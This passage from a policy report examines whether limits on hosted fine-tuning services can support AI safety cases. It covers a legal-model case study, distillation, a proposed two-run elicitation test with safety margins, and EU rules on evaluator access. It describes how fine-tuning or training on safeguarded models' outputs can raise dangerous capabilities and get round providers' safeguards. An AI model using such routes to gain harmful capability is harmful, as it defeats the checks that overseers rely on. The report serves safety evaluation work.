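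The restrictions wouldn't explain the whole difference between a gain of 18 and one of 6. A weaker model often has more left to learn from the same data, so it might gain more even if both models were fine-tuned under the same terms.

### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, moved from tuning commercial models to training an open-weight one. TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports that the company worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and had completed fine-tuning projects with several of them. Lorica (2026), who later spoke to Hron, reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the company began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA tuning, which improved the models at the target tasks but made them worse at others.

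According to the company's account in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), it made the change mainly for reasons other than the restrictions on fine-tuning services. The company worried about depending on another company's design and prices, and about needing a capability that no AI developer planned to build. It also had a huge archive and thousands of experts whose knowledge no general model had learned from.

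In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe building their model from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that already followed instructions, and updating all its weights. They first adjusted its values, such as its political neutrality, then continued pretraining on a mixture of legal, news and other text. Next came preference tuning and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model practised research with search tools. The pretraining mixture came to 200 billion tokens, according to Lorica. That is about 800 times as much text as fits into the 1 GB file that Google accepts for a tuning job.

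The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. The adversary in OpenAI's worst-case study, with $1 million for computing, could have paid for the final run but not for the work before it.

Chen and colleagues gave each model the same prompts and, where a test allowed tools, the same tools. These are some of the scores, in percent:

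| | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

After training, the open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.8 on legal work. It improved from 70.6% to 85.7% on one legal test of long assignments from legal practice. Its coding got worse, which would matter in a project that needed both legal knowledge and programming. Thomson Reuters could probably improve the model further, since Kardos-Nyheim writes that the company has used less than 10% of its content for continued pretraining.

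A newer open-weight model can also catch up quickly. GLM-5.2, which Thomson Reuters didn't train, came within 0.3 points of Thomson on legal work. A customer who had waited for GLM-5.2 would have got most of the gain on these tests without spending $40 million, but wouldn't have had the control that Thomson Reuters wanted.

The case is incomplete evidence about restricted tuning because it compares a tuned open-weight model with untuned closed ones. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on the same legal archive might have done better than Thomson. However, ordinary customers can't buy that training, because no Claude model seems to be open to public tuning. They can choose between an untuned Claude and an open-weight model that they can tune.

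The approach carries over from law to other subjects, including cybersecurity, where hacking skill is dangerous in a way that legal skill is not. Lorica reports that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, continued training Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text. Cisco is building the model into its security products.

Few companies could repeat the Thomson project, which had about 30 scientists and engineers and could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts in the company. The customers with the best private data are also the most able to leave restricted services. A small group with bad intentions would struggle to assemble similar resources, and a restricted closed service might be its easiest way to a more capable model.

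### Training on a closed model's outputs

Customers can also use a closed model to improve an open-weight one through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Usually, someone collects the teacher's answers to many questions and uses them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. AI developers distill their own models to make a small, cheap model behave more like a large one.

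Tinker also has a recipe for on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates answers and the teacher model scores them token by token. This requires the teacher's probability for every token the student generated, which providers of closed models generally don't offer, so the method mostly suits open-weight teachers.

Distillation needs a stronger teacher, and Chen and colleagues point out that the student typically can't surpass it. Distillation alone can therefore bring an open-weight model closer to the closed model's ordinary performance, but is unlikely to take it past the developer's evaluation result. Customers who want to go further need their own data or a reward signal. Thomson's training involved no large-scale distillation, so its gains didn't depend on copying a closed model.

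Providers' terms limit distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long banned customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Companies that sell training for open-weight models have similar terms. Thinking Machines bans the use of its services to develop competing products, and Together AI bans building competing AI products, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Uses and Content Restrictions*.

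These terms work best on companies with lawyers. Thomson Reuters, for instance, checked that the licences for all its training data and AI tools permitted their use. The terms are harder to enforce against others, a problem that *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) discusses in its comparison of developers' policies. A provider can't tell from a request for a worked solution whether the customer wants to read the solution or train a model on it. A company that trains a model only for its own staff may also not count as a competitor.

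Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on the outputs of well-safeguarded closed models can increase harmful capabilities in open-weight models. A provider's safeguards therefore don't fully prevent such gains, and limits on fine-tuning the closed model don't apply, because its weights never change. A developer who wants to claim that its model won't help anyone obtain a dangerous capability has to consider what other models could gain from training on its outputs.

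### Prompts, retrieval and tools

Customers can also improve a model's results without training it, by writing better prompts, giving it tools, or using retrieval software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

C3 AI, a business software company, tried these methods before training its own models. Its programming system is private, so general models had never learned it. Lorica reports that retrieval alone produced a pass rate of 11% on the company's coding test. With agents and tools, leading models reached about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. That is too slow for many commercial products, but the delay would matter little to someone who needed only a few good answers for a dangerous project.

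Access to specialist databases can also improve results, and it probably explains much of Thomson Reuters' lead in citations. Kardos-Nyheim reports that citations supported 83% of the claims in Thomson's research reports, against 65% and 68% for two leading closed models. Thomson was searching Westlaw and another legal database, while the other two had the open web. When all the models had only the web, Thomson was broadly competitive with the leaders, according to SiliconANGLE.

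Thomson Reuters argues that training produces gains that access to the right content cannot. Its scores support this for some tasks. On the long legal assignments, where the original Qwen model and Thomson had the same tools, training added 15 points. On legal research reports, the original model already scored 87.3% with those tools, and training raised this only to 88.9%.

A security firm could connect a closed model to its private records and testing software. If the developer evaluated the model without either, the firm's system might exceed the measured result with no fine-tuning. The developer would then have underestimated the model's capabilities, even if it had never offered a fine-tuning service.

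## Using the restrictions in a safety case

A developer that wants to rely on its fine-tuning service's restrictions in an inability argument has to measure how much they reduce its own model's capability. It needs a record of what customers can do, a training run through its own service, an allowance for data it doesn't have, and a rule for reassessing the claim when the restrictions change.

### Recording what customers can do

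The record should cover every company that hosts the model, because hosts differ in the fine-tuning they allow, as OpenAI and Microsoft do for GPT-5. For each host, the developer would list the training methods, the highest value allowed for each setting, any way to chain jobs together, and the customers who have access. The record should also include private contracts.

A developer can answer questions that outsiders can't. Google's engineers, for example, presumably know whether "adapter size" means rank and whether a second job merges the first adapter into the model. A reviewer would need both answers to judge how tight the limit is.

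The developer can also use the record to choose which services to test. If one host allows everything that another does and more, its customers' best result will be at least as high, so the developer can test that host alone. But if one host offers full fine-tuning without tools and another offers adapters with tools, the developer would need to test both.

### Two runs on the same data

The developer then has two teams each train a copy of the same model on the developer's own demonstrations. One team can use any method, while the other can use only the options in the record, including chains of jobs. Both get the same computing budget and number of attempts, because a gap between fifty careful tries and one try with default settings would mostly reflect effort. Both teams should also work on prompts and tools, which the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*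 treats as part of elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do. Finally, the developer gives both models the same test.

The provider's screening of training data can distort the comparison. If the screen rejects the developer's hacking demonstrations, the service team can report results only for the untuned model, and the restrictions will seem to prevent any capability gain. Yet a customer's ordinary technical records would pass the same screen. The developer should therefore turn the screen off for the test and keep all the other limits. It should also remove refusals from both models in the same way, or the test will partly measure refusal instead of capability.

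Call the unrestricted result E, as before, and the service result P. A customer with better data might score higher than P, so let g be the number of points that better data could add through the service. The best result for customers is then

R = P + g

and they stay at or below the developer's result when

g ≤ E − P

The gap between the two runs has to be at least as large as the advantage that customers get from their data. The developer can also check directly whether P + g is below the danger line, T, without using E. The unrestricted result matters most if the restrictions fail, because it is then the better guide to what people could do with the model.

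Suppose the untuned model scores 40, the danger line is 65 and the developer puts g at 6 points. These are some possible results:

| Unrestricted run | Service run | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | Customers could reach 51, so the ceiling of 55 holds |
| 55 | 54 | Customers could reach 60, above the ceiling but below the danger line |
| 55 | 58 | The unrestricted run was too weak |
| 41 | 41 | The model has little to gain from this data, or both runs failed |
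| 67 | 50 | Customers could reach 56, but the model can cross the danger line |

If the runs score 55 and 45, the developer can credit the restrictions with the 10-point difference. If they score 55 and 54, the restrictions remove almost none of the capability gain, and the safety case depends on the gap between 60 and 65.

If the service team scores 58, the unrestricted team missed something and has to try again, and E is at least 58 in the meantime.

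Two scores of 41 are harder to interpret. To test the training, the developer could use the same procedures to teach the model a harmless skill that other teams have already taught it. If the model doesn't learn the skill, the training is at fault. If it does, the developer has better reason to think that its demonstrations add little, as may have been the case with OpenAI's hacking exercises for gpt-oss.

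With 67 and 50, the developer can no longer make a plain inability argument, because the model can acquire the dangerous capability and only the service's terms and the security of the weights keep customers from reaching it. The developer would have to defend those terms as a control measure and show that they withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

#### Chance differences between the runs

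A small gap between the two models' scores may be partly due to chance. If the unrestricted model solves 300 of 500 test tasks and the service model solves 270, the gap is six percentage points. If the developer treats the two scores as separate samples, the gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 12 points.

Comparing the models task by task gives a better estimate. If only the service model fails on 50 tasks and only the unrestricted one fails on 20, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points and the plausible range for the gap between them narrows to roughly 3 to 9 points. This range accounts for chance variation in the test but not in training. Two training runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models, so each team should repeat its best run a few times.

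### An allowance for data the developer lacks

The developer can estimate part of g by tuning the model through the service on fractions of its demonstrations and extrapolating from the results. For data of a different kind, it could ask a few security firms or drug companies to tune the model on their own records and let the developer test the tuned models. The firms wouldn't have to let anyone else read the records.

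The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin of this sort when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for evaluations that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

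The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin. A developer could add up its allowances:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Service run | 50 |
| Customers' better data | 6 |
| Chance in the test | 3 |
| Better training methods over the next six months | 2 |
| Total | 61 |

The total is 61, four points below the danger line of 65. Adding the allowances is cautious in one way, because it is unlikely that everything will go wrong at once. However, the figure for customers' data is largely a guess, and a company that wants to sell the service has a reason to guess low. If the true figure were 12, the total would be 67. A reviewer should therefore check how large each allowance can get before the conclusion changes.

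### Conditions that reopen the claim

The results apply only to the options in the record. The developer should commit in advance to reopening the claim if:

- a host adds a model or training method, or raises a limit;
- an invitation-only option opens to more customers, or one customer negotiates wider terms;
- a customer's tuned model scores above P + g on the developer's test;
- researchers publish a training method that clearly beats the one in the unrestricted run;
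- someone steals the weights, or the company releases them;
- a fixed period has passed since the last test.

If the claim covers capability obtained from any model, a strong new open-weight model should reopen it as well.

The people who run the service have to follow this rule, and they may not think of raising the epoch limit as a safety decision. One practical arrangement would be to block any change to the menu until whoever is responsible for the safety case approves it. Some changes, such as a wider choice of batch sizes, would need only a quick check because they probably add little. Offering a base checkpoint or letting customers train with their own tools would require a new service run.

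The Code has similar provisions. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report listing the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. Opening a model to fine-tuning could well count as such a change.

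Signatories also have to update the report at least every six months, but only for their most capable models. Most of the models that customers can fine-tune are older or smaller, so the regular update would often not cover them. A safety case that relies on service restrictions therefore needs its own expiry date.

### How long the restrictions last

Premise 6 of the ceiling argument is that the restrictions last as long as the safety claim. They have not lasted well so far. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed ten closed models that customers could fine-tune: one from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google. A year later, AWS had withdrawn the Anthropic model, at least three of the others had passed their planned shutdown dates, and Google had added four newer models. A safety case based on the 2025 list would have been out of date within months, too cautious about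 some models and not cautious enough about others.

Most of these restrictions were commercial decisions, and commercial pressure can tighten or loosen them. For example, a rival's success with fine-tuning could persuade OpenAI to reopen its service with newer models and higher limits.

Tightening the restrictions on fine-tuning doesn't immediately remove capabilities customers have already gained if their tuned models keep running. A developer that discovers a dangerous gain would have to withdraw the tuned models as well as change the fine-tuning options it offers.

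Theft of the model would remove all the restrictions at once, and the developer couldn't restore them. If a company put the yearly risk of theft at 3%, the risk over four years would be about 11%. That risk matters a great deal for a model that scores 50 with restrictions and 67 without them, because the thief could reach the higher score. Theft would do much less damage to the safety case if the model stayed well below the danger line with or without restrictions.

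The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless a publicly downloadable model is more capable. That exemption makes sense for a claim about what people can obtain from any model, because a thief would gain little over the public model. It could undermine a claim about one closed model, because that model's restrictions depend on its weights staying secret.

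### What the EU rules say about fine-tuning

According to the European Commission, the Code is voluntary and its safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. The Code's chairs said they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties by other means and show that those means are adequate.

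The Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, and it gives fine-tuning as an example. Their methods must also at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Evaluations don't have to assume fine-tuning by users in every case, but they should account for it if those people could fine-tune the model, through a service or after a theft. A developer that tested the model only with prompts would have trouble justifying that choice.

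Under the Code, a company could also credit restrictions on its fine-tuning service as safeguards. Safeguards have to suit the way the company releases its model, and the examples include limiting access to vetted users and keeping the weights private at first. Limits on fine-tuning aren't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive. Safeguards have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes fine-tuning attacks. The more a safety decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test it.

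A company has to compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so it can't report only the restricted result. Fine-tuning the model both through the service and without the service's restrictions would provide much of the evidence.

A company can skip some of this work for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else about it may materially increase the risk. If customers can fine-tune the new model but couldn't fine-tune the old one, the company would have to explain why that difference doesn't materially increase the risk.

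#### Enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office could presumably ask a provider for the record of its fine-tuning options and the results of both runs.

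The European Commission gives providers longer to comply, until August 2, 2027, for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. The later deadline applies to GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service will probably stop taking new jobs on that model about seven months before then.

#### When a customer becomes a provider

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model can become a provider with duties of their own if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case. The European Commission presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model, and it expects few modifications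 to reach that level. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

Customers of a closed service usually don't know how much computing power the original training took. The law firm Freshfields explains that someone who can't estimate the figure should use a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk.

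Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For an invented model with 100 billion weights, one pass over Google's maximum file of about 250 million tokens would take

6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^8 = 1.5 × 10^20 operations

A customer would need about 22,000 passes to reach the threshold.

The rule determines who has duties. It doesn't require providers to assume fine-tuning when they test a model, and it gives no credit for restricting fine-tuning. It is also a poor guide to dangerous gains, since a customer can bring out a hidden skill with very little computing power. Even Thomson Reuters' final training run probably used far less than a third of the computing power needed to train the original model.

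By contrast, any further training by the original provider or on its behalf, however extensive, remains part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Hosted fine-tuning is hard to classify because the customer chooses the data but the provider does the training. However it is classified, the original provider will nearly always be the only company with full duties.

### What the companies' own frameworks say

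OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, described a test close to the one a safety case needs. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities and then test it with and without safeguards. It planned to do this at least every time effective training compute doubled.

OpenAI replaced that version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The ceiling argument treats such a result as an upper bound. A developer that accepts OpenAI's view can't present the result of one evaluation run as the most that customers could achieve, and would need to add a margin or repeat the tests.

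The 2025 version doesn't rule out giving credit for service restrictions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it is deployed, and that a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Limits on fine-tuning could be part of those safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to showing outsiders that its safeguards are sufficient, and publishing the limits without measuring how much they reduce capability gains wouldn't show that.

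An inability argument about hacking no longer works for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026 that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Limits on customers' training can't remove that ability. The ceiling argument remains useful for other domains and for the older, weaker models that customers can fine-tune.

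In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration and proposed early guidelines for them. The guidelines cover the training of frontier models, so they don't settle how to treat customers' fine-tuning.

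Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents, so a safety case for Claude or Gemini has to cite the version in force. The Code's rules on elicitation and safeguards also apply to companies that have signed it.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can't tell from a company's summary whether its unrestricted run was a serious attempt. They could find out by trying to beat its results, but they would need unfiltered fine-tuning, meaning they could train the model on their own data without the provider screening it.

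Charnock and colleagues argue that letting evaluators fine-tune a model gives a more reliable upper estimate of its capabilities than prompting. They consider this especially valuable when customers can modify the model, either through a service or because its weights are public. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users have it. Specialist evaluators may also have data and methods that the developer's team lacks, so their results help estimate g.

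Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators, and unfiltered fine-tuning belongs to the middle one. Evaluators at this level can also see the probabilities behind the model's outputs and the responses of its safety filters. Only the highest level lets them write their own training objective or inspect the model's full internal state. Companies have already let outsiders fine-tune closed models on their own data, but nobody appears to have piloted the highest level on a closed model.

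Evaluators often lack time as well as access. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That may be enough to try existing prompts, but preparing data, training a model, finding out why the run failed and training it again will take longer.

#### The developers' concerns

Developers have good reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. An evaluator who tunes a model for hacking ends up with a more dangerous model and a data set that shows how to make one. Either could leak, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse them. Detailed outputs may also let an evaluator work out trade secrets such as the model's size. An evaluator who tests several companies' models might unintentionally pass knowledge from one company to another.

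The company also needs staff to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release, when people with the right experience may not have time.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems at the middle level. The weights can stay on the company's servers while evaluators train through an interface. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each person did, and contracts can require secrecy. A single contact person and a common standard for evaluations would save staff time.

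A company that sells fine-tuning already has much of what an evaluator would need to repeat the developer's runs. It can accept data, train a model, run it privately and delete it afterwards. The evaluator could do the service run through the normal product with screening turned off. Repeating the unrestricted run would also require access to full fine-tuning and perhaps earlier checkpoints.

Signatories of the Code must involve qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code doesn't give them an explicit right to fine-tune.

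Access alone may not reveal the decisions behind a result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies make important choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. A public taxonomy would make the choices visible without dictating them. The developer could report how many rounds of training it did for an evaluation run, how much the last round raised the score, and why it stopped. If the last round added four points, the team probably stopped too early.

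### Duties for downstream developers

Williams and colleagues consider placing duties directly on the people who modify models. A downstream developer might have to test its model for new dangerous capabilities, or report risks and incidents. The law would then cover gains that the original developer couldn't foresee, such as those from a private data set.

The main objection is that small modifiers can't carry out the required evaluations. In Jesson's test of OpenAI's service, one supervised fine-tuning job cost $0.70. An evaluation to the Code's standard needs qualified experts and typically at least 20 business days, so it would cost many thousands of times as much as the training. Small modifiers may also lack the information about the underlying model that a proper evaluation requires. Requiring these evaluations of everyone would stop a great deal of harmless work.

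Regulators could limit the duty to modifiers who are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, but these modifiers are hard to identify. Computing power is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger. Subject matter is a better indicator, though a rule based on it would cover many harmless projects in medicine and security. A capability test would be the best indicator, but someone would have to pay for it before regulators could decide whether the duty applies.

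For closed models, the provider is usually better placed to do the testing, because it already hosts the tuned model. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will be needed to make original developers reduce the risks from modification, and that these might include limits on what customers may do. Such rules would make the restrictions more durable, because a company couldn't drop them merely to win customers. But the rules might encourage companies to restrict more than necessary, and could leave a regulator unable to step in when a company's safeguards fail.

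This approach doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody hosts every copy. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that governments keep monitoring downstream developers and prepare targeted duties for those who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers in the meantime. Incident reporting would be one of the easier duties to add later, and the Code already asks signatories to tell downstream modifiers where they can report serious incidents.
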